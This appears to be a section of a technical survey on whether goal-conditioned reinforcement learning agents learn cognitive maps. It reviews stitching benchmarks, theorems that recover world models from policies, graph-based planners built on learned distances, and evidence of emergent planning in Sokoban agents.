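Most tests of trained agents leave the maze unchanged and limit the training data instead. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *OGBench*, a set of standard tasks for agents that learn from recorded data, call the ability to combine separate trips *goal stitching*. In their "navigate" data, a noisy expert crosses the maze between random goals. In the "stitch" data, no trip covers more than four cells, so an agent may have to combine up to eight trips to reach a test goal. The percentages of goals reached in the large maze, by a moving point and by a four-legged robot (the "ant"), were:

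```
                               point                ant
                         navigate  stitch    navigate  stitch
copying recorded actions    29        7         24        3
contrastive learning        39        0         83       11
QRL (quasimetric)           86       84         75       18
HIQL (two-level policy)     58       13         91       67
```

Contrastive learning falls from 83% to 11% with the ant, which makes sense because its critic reflects the recorded trips, and none of the trips in the stitch data goes far. HIQL instead estimates the values of the best possible behaviour and uses them to train a high-level and a low-level policy. QRL's triangle inequality lets it combine short trips.

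In the same maze, QRL reached 84% of the goals with the point but only 18% with the ant. HIQL did far better with the ant. Because the agent must also learn to control its body, a low score on the stitch data doesn't show that it failed to learn how the maze connects. Learning from images makes the task harder still. *MSPR* (2026), which introduces a newer method, reports no method reaching more than 28% of the goals with the ant in the large maze after learning from images of short trips.

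A high score does not require a map, either. Suppose an agent in the corridor has data on trips from A to D and from D to G. *Temporal-difference learning* updates each state's value from the next state's value, so the value of reaching G can spread from D back to A. The agent could use these values to record the correct move from A towards G in a table and never compute a route again. Stitching would then happen during training, and the table would be out of date if a door opened later.

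Even this backward spread of values may be unnecessary. In *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025) compared methods that use it with *Monte Carlo* methods, which learn from what happened over the rest of each trip and have no step that joins one trip to another. Their agents pick up boxes on a grid and carry them to target positions. Three boxes on a 4 × 4 grid can occupy 560 different sets of positions.

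In one test, agents that had learned to move boxes between adjacent quarters of the board had to move them to the diagonally opposite quarter. Each half of the route was familiar, but the success rate fell quickly as the number of boxes grew. One reason is that an agent may move one box to the final quarter while others are still in the middle one, creating an arrangement it never saw in training. Temporal-difference learning could fail here too.

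In another test, agents trained with some boxes already on their targets and later had to move all the boxes. Monte Carlo agents lost little performance, often about as little as temporal-difference agents. Enlarging the critic helped both types of agent, and network size affected performance much more than the learning method did. Much of this generalization must therefore come from the network itself, which produces similar outputs in similar situations.

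### From nearby goals to distant ones

Myers and colleagues study a related ability they call *horizon generalization*, in which an agent trained only on nearby goals also reaches distant ones. They prove that this is possible if the agent always chooses the action that most reduces a quasimetric distance to its goal. Suppose such an agent acts optimally for every pair of states less than c apart. If a goal is less than 2c away, a shortest route to it has a waypoint less than c away. Planning invariance means the agent takes the same action for the goal as for the waypoint, so that action is optimal for both. Repeating the argument extends this to 4c, 8c and eventually every pair of states.

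In practice, each doubling introduces errors. Myers and colleagues let η be the fraction of the success rate that remains when the distance doubles. If an agent always succeeds up to distance 1, adding up its success over all distances gives

1 + η + 2η² + 4η³ + …

This sum is finite if η is less than 0.5 and infinite otherwise. In a simple navigation task, η was about 0.5 for contrastive agents that compared embeddings by straight-line distance and about 0.8 for an agent that used a quasimetric. At those rates, success at eight times the original distance would be about 13% of its starting level for the contrastive agents and 51% for the quasimetric agent. Myers and colleagues also trained simulated ants on goals at most 10 metres away and tested them on more distant ones. The learning method and the formula for comparing embeddings both affected how well the ants did, but no method generalized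 perfectly.

The proof requires good performance on nearby goals everywhere in the environment, so it does not cover places the agent has never seen. Planning invariance alone is also not enough, because a policy that moves at random ignores its goal and is therefore perfectly invariant, but rarely reaches it. Reaching more distant goals does not show that an agent could use a new door, because the connections between places stay the same throughout.

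### What interpolation can achieve

A network can often handle a new goal by choosing the same moves as it would for similar goals. Suppose an agent in the corridor receives coordinates and has trained on every goal except F. From every cell other than E, F and G, the correct move towards F is also correct for its neighbours, E and G. From E, the agent can move as if the goal were G, and from G as if it were E. The network can therefore find the right move from every cell by interpolating between neighbouring goals, without working out a route.

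The same can happen with a start-goal pair left out of training, if the data include similar pairs. Opening a door is a harder test because it makes some familiar answers wrong. Before the door opens, the agent at B moves down for every goal except A. Afterwards, it should move up for G but still down for D and E, and the old answers give it no reason to treat G differently from them.

An agent can learn to use a particular shortcut if it encounters that shortcut during training. In *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Borisyuk (2024) trained agents with memory to reach a fixed goal in a simulated arena. In each episode, a shortcut was open with probability p. By the end of training, agents trained with p = 0.1 took the shortcut about half the time when it was open, and those trained with p of at least 0.3 took it nearly every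 time.

These agents had only one goal, so they were not goal-conditioned. The closed shortcut appeared as a purple wall, while other walls were white, so an agent could learn one route for when it saw purple and another for when it did not. The result shows how much exposure an agent needs to learn to take a shortcut reliably, but it does not test for a map, because the agents had practised both routes. Such a test would have to keep the shortcut closed throughout training and open it only afterwards.

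More recent agents have trained in many mazes, which rules out memorising a single layout. *HRM-Agent* (2025) describes an agent that learned to reach random goals while doors opened and closed during the episode. But the agent receives the whole current maze at every step, including the walls, doors and goal. It may have learned to find routes on a map it is given, which does not require remembering how places connect.

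Jin and Jia tested memory more directly. Their agents first took long or roundabout paths in a random maze, then shortened them on later attempts and often found shortcuts around obstacles. Random networks, and networks without the gates that control what the memory keeps, rarely did this. Jin and Jia note that reaching goals quickly over several trials does not show whether an agent has encoded spatial relationships or memorised patterns. An agent can shorten its path by leaving out dead ends it has already tried, as the memory-transplant results also suggest. Opening a wall after the path had settled would help distinguish such pruning from the use of a map.

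## Does success at many goals imply a model of the environment?

Every test so far concerns particular agents in particular environments, but a proof could cover all agents of a certain kind, including those whose networks nobody can inspect. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent succeeds often enough at a certain family of goals, anyone who can query its policy can work out roughly what each action does in each state. In the U-shaped corridor, this would mean recovering the state graph.

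### The assumptions and the bound

The theorem covers environments with finitely many states and at least two actions, in which the agent can get from any state to any other and always observes its current state. The probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state doesn't change over time. Richens and colleagues define a world model as a set of estimates of these probabilities with a known limit on the error.

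In the simplest goals, the agent must reach certain states or take certain actions, either now, at the next step or eventually. A *sequential goal* is an ordered list of these, and its *depth* n is the number of items. "Reach C, then E, then G" has depth 3. A goal can also include alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

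The *failure rate* δ compares the agent with the best possible one. On every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the highest achievable chance. If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time and δ = 0.25, this agent must succeed at least 60% of the time. It must also be deterministic, which means that it always takes the same action in the same circumstances. Its design and training don't matter. For any such agent with n greater than 1, the policy determines an estimate of each P whose error is at most

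√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

With n = 101, this gives:

```
P        δ      largest error
0.5      0      0.071
0.5      0.5    0.10
0.01     0      0.014
```

In the last row, the error can be larger than P itself, so the agent need not have learned about rare transitions. If P is 0 or 1, the bound is zero for any δ below 1, so the recovered state graph would be exact in a maze where each action always has the same result in a given state.

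### Reading a probability from a choice

Suppose the floor at D is slippery, so that moving right takes the agent to E with probability 0.3 and otherwise leaves it at D. To find this number, we can offer the agent a goal with two alternatives:

- move up now, then try moving right from D ten times and reach E at most k times
- move down now, then try moving right from D ten times and reach E more than k times

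The first move only reveals which alternative the agent has chosen. The agent never has to carry out the rest. Its best chances of success are:

```
k     at most k     more than k
1       0.15           0.85
2       0.38           0.62
3       0.65           0.35
4       0.85           0.15
```

An optimal agent moves down when k is 2 or less and up when k is 3 or more. It switches at 3 out of 10, which gives an estimate of 0.3. An agent with δ = 0.5 may pick the worse alternative if that alternative's chance of success is at least half the better one's, so it could switch at 2, 3 or 4.

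The general bound follows from the same reasoning. Let X be the number of successes in N tries, and k\* the value of k at which the agent switches. The agent's choices on either side of the switch imply that

- the probability that X ≤ k\* is at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ)
- the probability that X ≥ k\* is at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ)

So k\* can't be far out in either tail of the distribution. By Chebyshev's one-sided inequality, the probability of being t or more standard deviations from the mean on one side is at most 1/(1 + t²). Together, these two facts put k\* within 1/√(1 − δ) standard deviations of the mean. The mean is NP and the standard deviation is √(NP(1 − P)), and dividing by N turns the counts into probabilities. Each try adds two items to the goal and the opening move adds one, so N tries need a depth of 2N + 1, and a depth of 101 allows 50 tries.

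Depth in this proof therefore measures how often the agent repeats one action, not how long a route it can plan. More repetitions reveal rarer events. If a door opens on 1% of attempts, it has about a 60% chance of staying shut for all 50 tries. An optimal agent then chooses "at most k" for every k, as it would if the door never opened. Its choices would first differ at 69 tries, or a depth of 139.

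### Recovering a model from trained agents

Richens and colleagues tested the idea in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible results in any state. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement, with ten agents for each amount. The extraction used simpler goals, which offered a choice between a run of successes and a run of failures. The average errors in the recovered probabilities included:

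```
steps of experience     depth 10     depth 50     depth 600
500                      0.171        0.157        0.155
2,000                    0.111        0.077        0.072
10,000                   0.066        0.034        0.031
```

At every depth, the agents failed completely on some goals, so δ was 1 and the theorem gave no guarantee. The extraction still worked, and it produced more accurate models from agents that could handle deeper goals with an average failure rate of 4%.

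However, the designers had built these agents to learn an explicit model and plan with it. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a model known to be there, but not that an agent without a built-in model acquires one. Most of the remaining error probably came from the agents' limited experience. They took 10,000 steps spread over 100 state-action pairs, so they observed each pair about 100 times, and a probability of 0.2 estimated from 100 observations is off by about 0.03 on average.

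### Immediate goals and the good regulator

According to a second theorem in the same paper, an agent can be optimal for every goal that must be reached at the very next step without encoding a model. It only has to know which action gives the best chance of reaching the goal, and this doesn't reveal how large the chance is. For example, if all actions in a state have the same effects, every choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are, so an observer of the agent's choices can't rule out any value of P from 0 to 1.

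This result helps explain what is wrong with an older claim. In 1970, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published the good regulator theorem under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". According to Richens and colleagues, the theorem shows that, under strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must follow a deterministic rule. Conant and Ashby interpreted this rule as a model because it assigns an action to each state. But the rule may assign the same action to every state. If a room is always too cold, the best regulator may be a heater that never switches off, and on this interpretation the heater's rule would count as a model of the room.

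*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) attributes the problem to easy tasks, because constant policies can be good enough for immediate control but fail once a task requires several coordinated steps. The either-or goals rule out constant policies. For example, on the slippery floor, an agent that always moved up first would choose "at most 0 successes" (a 3% chance) over "more than 0" (a 97% chance).

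### Do agents train on such goals?

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, object that the goals in the proof are unnatural, and that succeeding at them is equivalent to modelling the transition probabilities. For example, in the corridor without the slippery floor, the goal "move up now and later fail to get from A to B by moving down, or move down now and later succeed" is a roundabout way of asking whether moving down from A leads to B. With seven cells, four moves and seven possible results, there are 196 such questions, and an agent that answers them all correctly has been tested on the entire map.

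The goals also require little navigational skill. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, points out that they have no time limit, so an agent can move at random after the opening move and still succeed, because it will eventually reach D and happen to move right. An agent could therefore have a perfect record on these goals, and a policy that reveals the whole state graph, without ever taking a short route on purpose.

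Ordinary training uses goals such as "reach G". This goal has depth 1, but the agent doesn't have to reach G at the next step, so neither theorem covers it. With no time limit, an agent that wandered at random would be optimal for every such goal without knowing anything about the layout.

Real goal-conditioned agents usually get more reward for arriving sooner, so their policies must contain more information. Harwood and colleagues calculated how much for an agent with a single reward function. With S states and m actions, there are m^S policies that pick one action in each state. Swapping the effects of two actions in a state turns an environment where one policy is optimal into one where another is, so if all environments are equally likely beforehand, each policy is optimal in an equal share of them. Learning which policy is optimal therefore leaves only 1/m^S of the environments possible,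 which provides S log₂ m bits of information.

For 20 states and 5 actions, this comes to about 46 bits, while the environment has 1,900 independent transition probabilities. The amount is the same if the agent maximises reward over one step instead of many, provided it could start in any state. This is consistent with the theorem about immediate goals, because the 46 bits indicate which actions are better than others, which can be informative without limiting any single probability.

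Training on many goals adds information, but only a limited amount. In this environment, a table of the best next move for every pair of a start and a different goal would have 380 entries and hold at most 882 bits, less than half a bit for each transition probability. So even perfect performance on all ordinary goals would not reveal the probabilities accurately in a typical environment of this size. A maze where each action has a fixed result is easier to reconstruct, but the table still leaves gaps. In the corridor, the agent at A always moves down, so its table doesn't record where moving right would take it. The proof's goals fill this gap by making the agent try every action in every state.

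### Agents that randomise, cannot see everything or fail unevenly

Cifuentes extended the theorem to agents that choose actions probabilistically, provided δ is below 0.5. This method needs the limit because an agent that tosses a coin between the two alternatives and then wanders at random succeeds exactly half the time, which is at least half as often as the best possible agent, even though it has no information about the environment. The guarantee is also weaker than for deterministic agents. With 50 tries and P = 0.5, the largest error is 0.11 at δ = 0 and 0.18 at δ = 0.4, compared with 0.071 and 0.091 for deterministic agents.

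Cifuentes also simplified the goals. For 50 tries, the original either-or goal covers every possible sequence of successes and failures, more than a quadrillion. The new version has two alternatives, a run of r successes or a run of s failures, with probabilities Pʳ and (1 − P)ˢ. If P = 0.1, an optimal agent prefers 21 failures in a row to a single success, but prefers the success to 22 failures. Solving P = (1 − P)²¹·⁵ gives an estimate of 0.101. For deterministic agents, the estimate's error shrinks roughly in proportion to log N / N.

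The theorem holds even for agents that can't observe their state, such as an agent in an environment where every cell looks the same. Cifuentes explains that the goals still refer to the true cells, so the agent can achieve one without noticing. To choose well at the start, it must already have the right probabilities, but it never has to know where it is. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent in such an environment would not need to know the layout. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for taking too long might make the theorem false.

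Nayebi deals with limited observation by testing predictions about what the agent will observe. In the corridor, an agent that sees only the adjacent walls can't tell A from G by sight, because both are dead ends with an opening below. Suppose it must bet on whether moving down twice and then right will leave it in a corner. It will if the agent starts at G, because it stops at E, but not if it starts at A, because it ends up at D. An agent whose memory is the same in both places must bet the same way, so it will be right only half the time if the two places are equally likely. Nayebi proves more generally that if an agent does well on such bets, its memory must distinguish any histories that call for opposite, confident bets. This gives a theoretical reason to expect useful spatial memory in agents like the blind navigators, though their training did not include such bets.

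Nayebi's results also require only a low average failure rate, which is more realistic than requiring success at every goal. But the error bound on the recovered probabilities never drops below that average failure rate, however deep the goals are. Nayebi stresses that the structure an agent must have depends on the tasks, since nothing can force it to keep distinctions that are "never tested by the goals".

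In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) question whether any realistic agent could keep a fixed failure rate as goals get deeper. An agent that does 1% worse than the best possible agent on each of 100 successive steps has about 37% of the best agent's chance of success. They prove that, for a suboptimal deterministic agent that chooses actions from only the current state and the goal, no fixed limit below 1 on the failure rate holds at every depth. Such an agent can't track its progress through a sequence, so the result is weaker evidence about agents with memory.

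They propose checking one transition at a time instead, using goals that let the agent choose between exactly r successes and exactly r + 1. With 50 tries, P = 0.5 and δ = 0, this reduces the largest error to about 0.01. The method needs the true value of P, or a good estimate of it, to certify that the agent knows a transition, so it can check an agent's knowledge but not discover an unknown layout. They also show that where an agent performs badly, an observer can construct a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour would look competent.

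In a 625-state maze, agents with incomplete knowledge took nearly optimal routes to a key and a door when these were at certified transitions, but often got stuck in loops when they were at uncertified ones. These agents, too, planned with an explicit model. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) proves a related theorem for partial models, which cover only the actions that serve an agent's intended tasks.

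### From a recoverable model to a cognitive map

These theorems establish a form of presence, the weakest of the four claims about cognitive maps. Zhu's *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that "world model" has no settled meaning, and that even a policy can be seen as implicitly containing one. Richens, Everitt and Abel say explicitly that their theorem proves a model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. The title of the conference version, *General agents need world models* (2025), nevertheless suggests that agents depend on their models.

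The theorem also leaves open where the model is stored. The policy is computed from the network's activations, so the information must be somewhere in the network, but it need not be in an embedding or be arranged like a map. A list of 196 separate answers about the corridor would satisfy the theorem. Finding out how an agent stores the information requires decoding and interventions. The theorem doesn't establish that the model was learned, since designers could have supplied it, for example by programming in those 196 answers.

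The successor representation shows how far apart having a model and using it can be. If P now stands for the matrix of one-step probabilities under the agent's policy, rearranging the formula for the table of expected visits, M, gives

P = (I − M⁻¹) / γ

so anyone with the exact table can recover every connection the agent uses. In the corridor with a new door, however, the agent that relied on this table still set off the long way round, because it only looked up expected visits and never worked backwards to the connections.

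The theorem also assumes that the environment stays the same, so it gives no guarantee about agents that face new doors or blocked routes. Richens and colleagues cite an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt, which shows that an agent able to adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model. They argue that adapting to such changes takes strictly more knowledge than reaching new goals in a fixed environment. If two features of the environment always change together, an agent can predict both without knowing which one causes the other, and it needs that causal knowledge only if something breaks the link between them.

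## How can a learned map be used to plan?

Even if an agent's representations record how states connect, the agent still needs a procedure for turning those connections into a route. Researchers can add an external one by running a standard search algorithm over the states the agent remembers, using the agent's learned distances to decide which states are adjacent.

### Searching through remembered states

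Goal-conditioned agents often reach nearby goals reliably but fail at distant ones. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2019), in *Search on the Replay Buffer*, break a distant goal into a chain of near ones:

1. Train an agent with a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches its goal. The critic's estimate of the total reward is then minus the expected number of steps, so it also serves as a distance.
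2. Take states from the replay buffer, the store of the agent's past experience, and estimate the distance between every pair in both directions.
3. Draw an edge wherever the estimate is below a cutoff, and ignore longer distances.
4. Add the current state and the goal, then find the shortest path with Dijkstra's algorithm, which works outwards from the start in order of distance.
5. Give the policy the first waypoint on the path as its goal.

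In the U-shaped corridor, if the distances are correct and each edge covers at most two steps, the path from A to G could run through C and E. The policy then only has to reach waypoints that are at most two steps away.

In two simple mazes, one of them U-shaped, the policy alone failed to reach distant goals, but with search it reached goals more than 100 steps away with little drop in success rate. In a simulated house, where the agent received only images, it reached about 90% of goals up to 20 steps away with search, while the success rate of earlier methods fell quickly with distance.

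One of those methods also searched a graph, but it learned its distances from random behaviour. When Eysenbach and colleagues gave their planner that method's policy, it succeeded just as often. Their planner's distances were better than the other method's at predicting whether the policy would get from one state to another, so its advantage probably came from the distances.

They also trained an agent in 100 houses and tested it in 22 new ones, building a graph of each new house from 1,000 random observations. The agent reached almost 80% of goals ten steps away, compared with less than 20% for the policy alone. The critic had learned to estimate the distance between two places from their images, and these estimates were enough to build a usable map of a new house.

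### What one false edge does

A shortest-path search favours edges whose estimated lengths are too short. Suppose a planner computes the corridor's distances from coordinates and keeps edges up to length 2. Eleven of the graph's 13 edges correctly join cells one or two steps apart, but A–G and B–F go through the wall. The false edge from A to G has length 2, while the shortest real route in the graph, through B, D and F, has length 4.83. The planner therefore sends the agent into the wall, and when it searches again from A, it sends the agent there again.

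The two false edges also divert trips between A and F and between B and G. A single false edge diverts more trips in a longer corridor. If 100 cells form a chain and a false edge of length 2 joins the ends, it diverts the shortest path for 1,225 of the 4,950 pairs of cells.

A missing edge matters less if other edges can replace it. Removing C–D from the 11 correct edges leaves every cell reachable from every other and lengthens the shortest path for only three pairs. With a cutoff of 1, however, the graph has only the six links of the corridor, and losing C–D separates 12 of the 21 pairs. The planner can detect this because it finds no path, and it can then fall back on the ordinary policy. A false edge is harder to detect because the planner still finds a path, and the resulting plan looks excellent.

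Eysenbach and colleagues call a false edge a "wormhole". To avoid wormholes, they train several critics with different initial weights and use the average or largest of their distance estimates, so that one critic's mistake is less likely to create an edge. This raised success by 10 to 20% for goals at least ten steps away. It helps less when the critics make the same mistake. For example, if they all rely on coordinates, they will all estimate that A is close to G.

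### Smaller graphs built from landmarks

With fewer states, the planner has fewer pairs to compare and fewer chances of a false edge. *Mapping State Space using Landmarks for Universal Goal Reaching* (Huang, Liu and Su, 2019) uses farthest-point sampling to choose landmarks, repeatedly adding the state whose nearest landmark is furthest away. Starting from A in the corridor and using route distances, it would add G and then D. A cutoff of 3 steps connects these landmarks in the chain A–D–G, but if the cutoff is 2, they have no edges. Huang and colleagues describe this failure when the cutoff is too small.

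In a four-room maze, they compared estimated distances with the lengths of the true shortest paths. Early in training, distances calculated through the landmarks were much more accurate than the critic's direct estimates. In a large maze with a four-legged robot and sparse rewards, the planner reached half its goals after 2 million steps, while HIRO, which learns its high-level policy instead of searching, reached none. With denser rewards, the gap was much smaller (90% against 80%).

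Zhang, Yang and Stadie (*World Model as a Graph*, 2020) learn the landmarks too. They train an encoder so that the squared distance between two embeddings matches the number of steps between their states, averaged over the two directions. They then cluster the embeddings and decode each cluster's centre into a landmark. In a hard maze for the four-legged robot, their method used 50 landmarks, compared with 400 for Huang and colleagues' method and tens of thousands for search on the replay buffer. It was the only one of the three that consistently crossed the whole maze after training on shorter trips.

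They found that wormholes could make other planners switch repeatedly between subgoals and go round in loops. Their planner has three safeguards:

- It keeps the same subgoal for as many steps as it expects the trip to take.
- When it replans, it excludes the subgoal it has just pursued.
- It replaces the minimum over possible paths with a weighted average that favours short ones, so that a single bad edge has less influence.

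A planner that recalculated the shortest path at every step did clearly worse. But these safeguards don't remove the false edge. In the corridor with coordinate distances, an agent that fails to get from A to G excludes G and moves to B. There it excludes B, and its best options are to return to A and try G again, or to try F, which is also behind the wall. Deleting each edge after a failed attempt would leave the real route after two failures, but it would also delete a good edge if the agent failed by bad luck. Zhang, Yang and Stadie also report that their results depend heavily on the cutoff.

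### Graph planners in 2026

Another way to avoid false edges is to accept only connections the agent has travelled. *Enhancing Exploration and Exploitation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Subgoal Graph Learning* (Zhang and Xing, 2026) divides a learned subgoal space into squares and sets the length of the edge between two squares to the fewest steps the agent has taken between them. No edge goes through a wall, because no recorded trip does. However, if the embedding places two sides of a wall in the same square, a route can enter the square on one side of the wall and leave on the other.

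Like G4RL, their method uses its graph during training. Search finds routes to the edge of the explored area, and the high-level policy learns to propose points along routes in the graph. The low-level policy learns to act the same way for a distant subgoal as for a nearer one on the same route. Other researchers measured this consistency by replacing goals with waypoints. The policies can therefore learn to do some of the planning.

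*Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors* (Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison. It starts with an existing world model that predicts how actions change an image's embedding. The planner uses this model to simulate many action sequences and picks the one whose predicted final embedding is closest to that of the goal image. It has no goal-conditioned policy, but it depends on embedding distance in the same way.

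To test that distance, they took pairs of neighbouring states and checked whether the one with the shorter route to the goal also had the closer embedding. In a medium-sized maze, it did 99% of the time one move from the goal but only 59% of the time six moves away, where guessing would give 50%. The rank correlation between embedding distance and walking distance was 0.97 near the goal and 0.17 far from it. Counting moves along a graph of nearby embeddings, which relies only on the more accurate short distances, raised the correlation for distant states to 0.69.

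The graph stores every fifth frame of the training recordings. One kind of edge joins consecutive frames, and another joins frames from anywhere in the recordings whose embeddings are closer than a typical single move. None of the 994,834 edges of the second kind in the medium maze crossed a wall. That threshold would be less safe with walls thinner than one move. The planner aims for a point a few moves ahead on the shortest path, and success rose sharply:

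```
                        steps to goal    aiming at goal    using graph
medium maze                  200              13%              85%
large maze                   400               8%              87%
pushing a T-shaped block     150               5%              71%
```

In the medium maze, Sakib and colleagues also changed only the target and kept the original search over actions. This change alone produced nearly the whole gain, so the improvement came from better targets rather than a stronger search. Placing the target twelve moves ahead instead of six cut success from 83% to 35%, as one would expect if embedding distance is reliable only over short distances.

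Missing many edges at once was very harmful. Without the edges between recordings, success in the medium maze fell from 86% to 6%. The evidence that false edges are harmful is less direct. Another planner, NGC, which keeps only 5,000 frames, reached every goal in the medium maze. In the large maze, 9.51% of its edges were false long jumps, and it reached 24% of the goals, compared with 76% for the full graph. But the two planners also differ in other ways, which could explain some of the gap.

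Pushing a block creates a subtler kind of false edge, between two frames that have similar embeddings although the block has moved and no push connects them. To discourage these edges, the researchers weighted switches between recordings three times as heavily as steps within one. With the target three moves ahead, this raised success from 30% to 72%. The settings for pushing, which also use a nearer target, reached only 13% success in the large maze, where a route has to combine many recordings. A graph's edges need to reflect what the agent can do, which differs between tasks.

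The agent must also be able to follow the plan. Goal-conditioned policies trained on recorded data reached at most 21% of distant goals in the medium maze when given waypoints from the same graph.

### Planning by interpolation

Some methods find waypoints without a graph. In *Goal Reduction with Loop-Removal Accelerates RL and Models Human Brain Activity*, Cheng and Brown use random walks with the loops removed to train a network to propose a subgoal between the current state and the goal. In the corridor, the walk A, B, C, B, C, D would become A, B, C, D. The network can then treat that subgoal as the goal and propose a nearer one. Removing the loops brought the subgoals closer to the shortest path.

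Eysenbach, Myers and colleagues (2024), in *Inference via Interpolation*, show that under certain conditions, contrastive embeddings allow waypoints to be calculated directly. Their score for a future state x, starting from x₀, is

−½‖Wψ(x₀) − ψ(x)‖²

where ψ is the encoder and W is a learned matrix that turns the embedding of the present into a prediction of the future. They make two assumptions. Training must reach its ideal solution, so that the score gives the log probability ratio up to a constant. The embeddings, taken over all states, must also follow a Gaussian distribution with the same variance c in every direction. The embedding of a waypoint between x₀ and a goal g then has a Gaussian distribution too, with mean

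Σ[Wψ(x₀) + Wᵀψ(g)], where Σ⁻¹ = (c/(c+1))WᵀW + ((c+1)/c)I

If W is the identity matrix and c is large, Σ is close to I/2 and the mean is halfway between the start and goal embeddings. For several waypoints, the means are evenly spaced along the line between them.

If an embedding unrolls the corridor into a line, with A at 0 and G at 6, the midpoint is 3, which is D. The midpoint between the spatial coordinates of A and G is (1,0), which is inside the wall.

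Eysenbach and colleagues tested this in a two-dimensional maze with a controller that steers towards its target and cannot reach distant goals by itself. Following interpolated waypoints raised success on the hardest goals from 18% to 84%. Interpolating principal components of the observations did not help, a useful control because PCA cannot turn the maze's winding paths into straight lines. Interpolating in VIP, another embedding trained to represent distances in time, did not help either. They suggest that VIP probably encodes similar information, but not in a form that makes planning easy.

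Interpolation has trouble when there are two good routes. In the ring of four rooms, suppose the embedding places the rooms at the corners of a square. The trip from P to R can go through Q or S, but the midpoint between P and R is the centre of the square, equally far from all four rooms. A graph search would pick one of the routes. A single Gaussian cannot represent the choice between them, so the theorem's assumptions must fail for an environment like this.

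### Straightening the embedding

*Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning* changes the embedding itself so that a planner can head straight for the goal. For three consecutive embeddings z₁, z₂ and z₃, it adds the penalty

1 − cos(z₂ − z₁, z₃ − z₂)

to the loss for predicting the next embedding. The penalty is 0 if the second step continues in the same direction as the first. With plain coordinates, a trip from A to G in the corridor incurs a penalty of 1 at each of the two corners, C and E. Unrolling the corridor removes both.

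The penalty doesn't depend on the length of each step. Points A, B and C at 0, 1 and 10 lie on a straight line, even though the second step is nine times as long as the first. So the penalty doesn't guarantee that distance on the map is proportional to the number of steps, although the study's maze heat maps show a close match.

The planner adjusts a sequence of actions by gradient descent until the predicted final embedding is as close as possible to the goal's. The study compared a frozen image encoder, the same encoder with an extra trained layer, and that trained layer with the straightening penalty. The percentages of goals reached, for goals at most 25 steps away, were:

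```
                      frozen    trained    straightened
planning once
  room with a wall      53        80           91
  U-shaped maze         35        44           94
  medium maze           41        72           83
  pushing a block       56        70           77
replanning
  room with a wall      77        91          100
  U-shaped maze         81        81          100
  medium maze           77        97           99
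  pushing a block       66        79           85
```

The largest gain was in the U-shaped maze, where straight-line distance is especially misleading. Better distance estimates may not be the only reason for the gains, since the study also proves that, for a linear model, straighter paths make planning easier for gradient descent. But a planner that samples action sequences instead of using gradients also improved, so easier gradient descent is unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

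With goals 50 steps away and replanning, the penalty raised success in the medium maze from 72% to 88%, but success at pushing a block fell from 27% to 24%. The graph planner was tested at distances up to eight times as long, and nobody has tested whether a straightened embedding still gives the right direction that far from the goal. Distance in the embedding is also the same both ways, so it cannot represent a one-way door.

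### Can a network plan without a planner attached?

In all these methods, the designers wrote the search, the interpolation rule or the optimiser, as they did for the planner that learned from random exploration. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for planning inside an agent that had none of these built in. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 board. Looking ahead helps because a bad push can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

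The network receives the whole board as input, and each of its three memory layers stores a small vector for every square. It updates this memory three times before each move. Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets those evaluations influence what it does.

They first trained linear decoders to predict, from each square's vector, the direction from which the agent will next step onto that square and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. The decoders could also output "never" for either one. They did much better than similar decoders given the board itself, so the network had computed something about its future moves. The decoded directions often formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

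When the agent had to wait five steps before moving, the decoded plans became more accurate with each internal update. In some examples, routes grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and the network abandoned a short route that was blocked. Extra time began to help the agent solve more puzzles at about the same point in training that these plans became decodable.

On boards with a short and a long route, they then added the decoder's vector for "never" to the agent's activations for squares on the short route, and a direction vector to those at the start of the long one. In the final layer, this made the agent walk the long way in 98.8% of cases and push a box the long way in 80.6%. Random vectors of similar size succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1%. The agent's behaviour therefore depends on the plan these vectors encode, and not only on the size of the change.

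*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traces part of the planning mechanism in a Sokoban network. Certain channels of the network's memory store the direction it plans to push a box from each square. The weights connecting these channels encode how each move changes a position, and they extend a route one square at a time from both ends. When the route meets an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, which allows another route to form.

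The Sokoban results are good evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning can produce a planner, but not evidence that the network has learned a map. A plan lists the moves for one trip, whereas a map also records connections the trip doesn't need. The Sokoban decoders recover where the agent will go, and they label squares it will never enter "never" whether or not it could reach them.

Like HRM-Agent, the Sokoban agent sees every wall at every step, so it never has to remember a layout. The weights that Taufeeque and colleagues describe are closer to a world model, because they represent part of what each action does. They apply to any board, and the connections come from the board.

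The network's design also helps because its memory has the same grid layout as the puzzle. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a different kind of network and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. To link internal planning to a cognitive map, one could hide the walls after the agent had explored a board, give it a new target, and decode its plan before it moved. A correct route around the hidden walls would have to come from the agent's memory of the layout.

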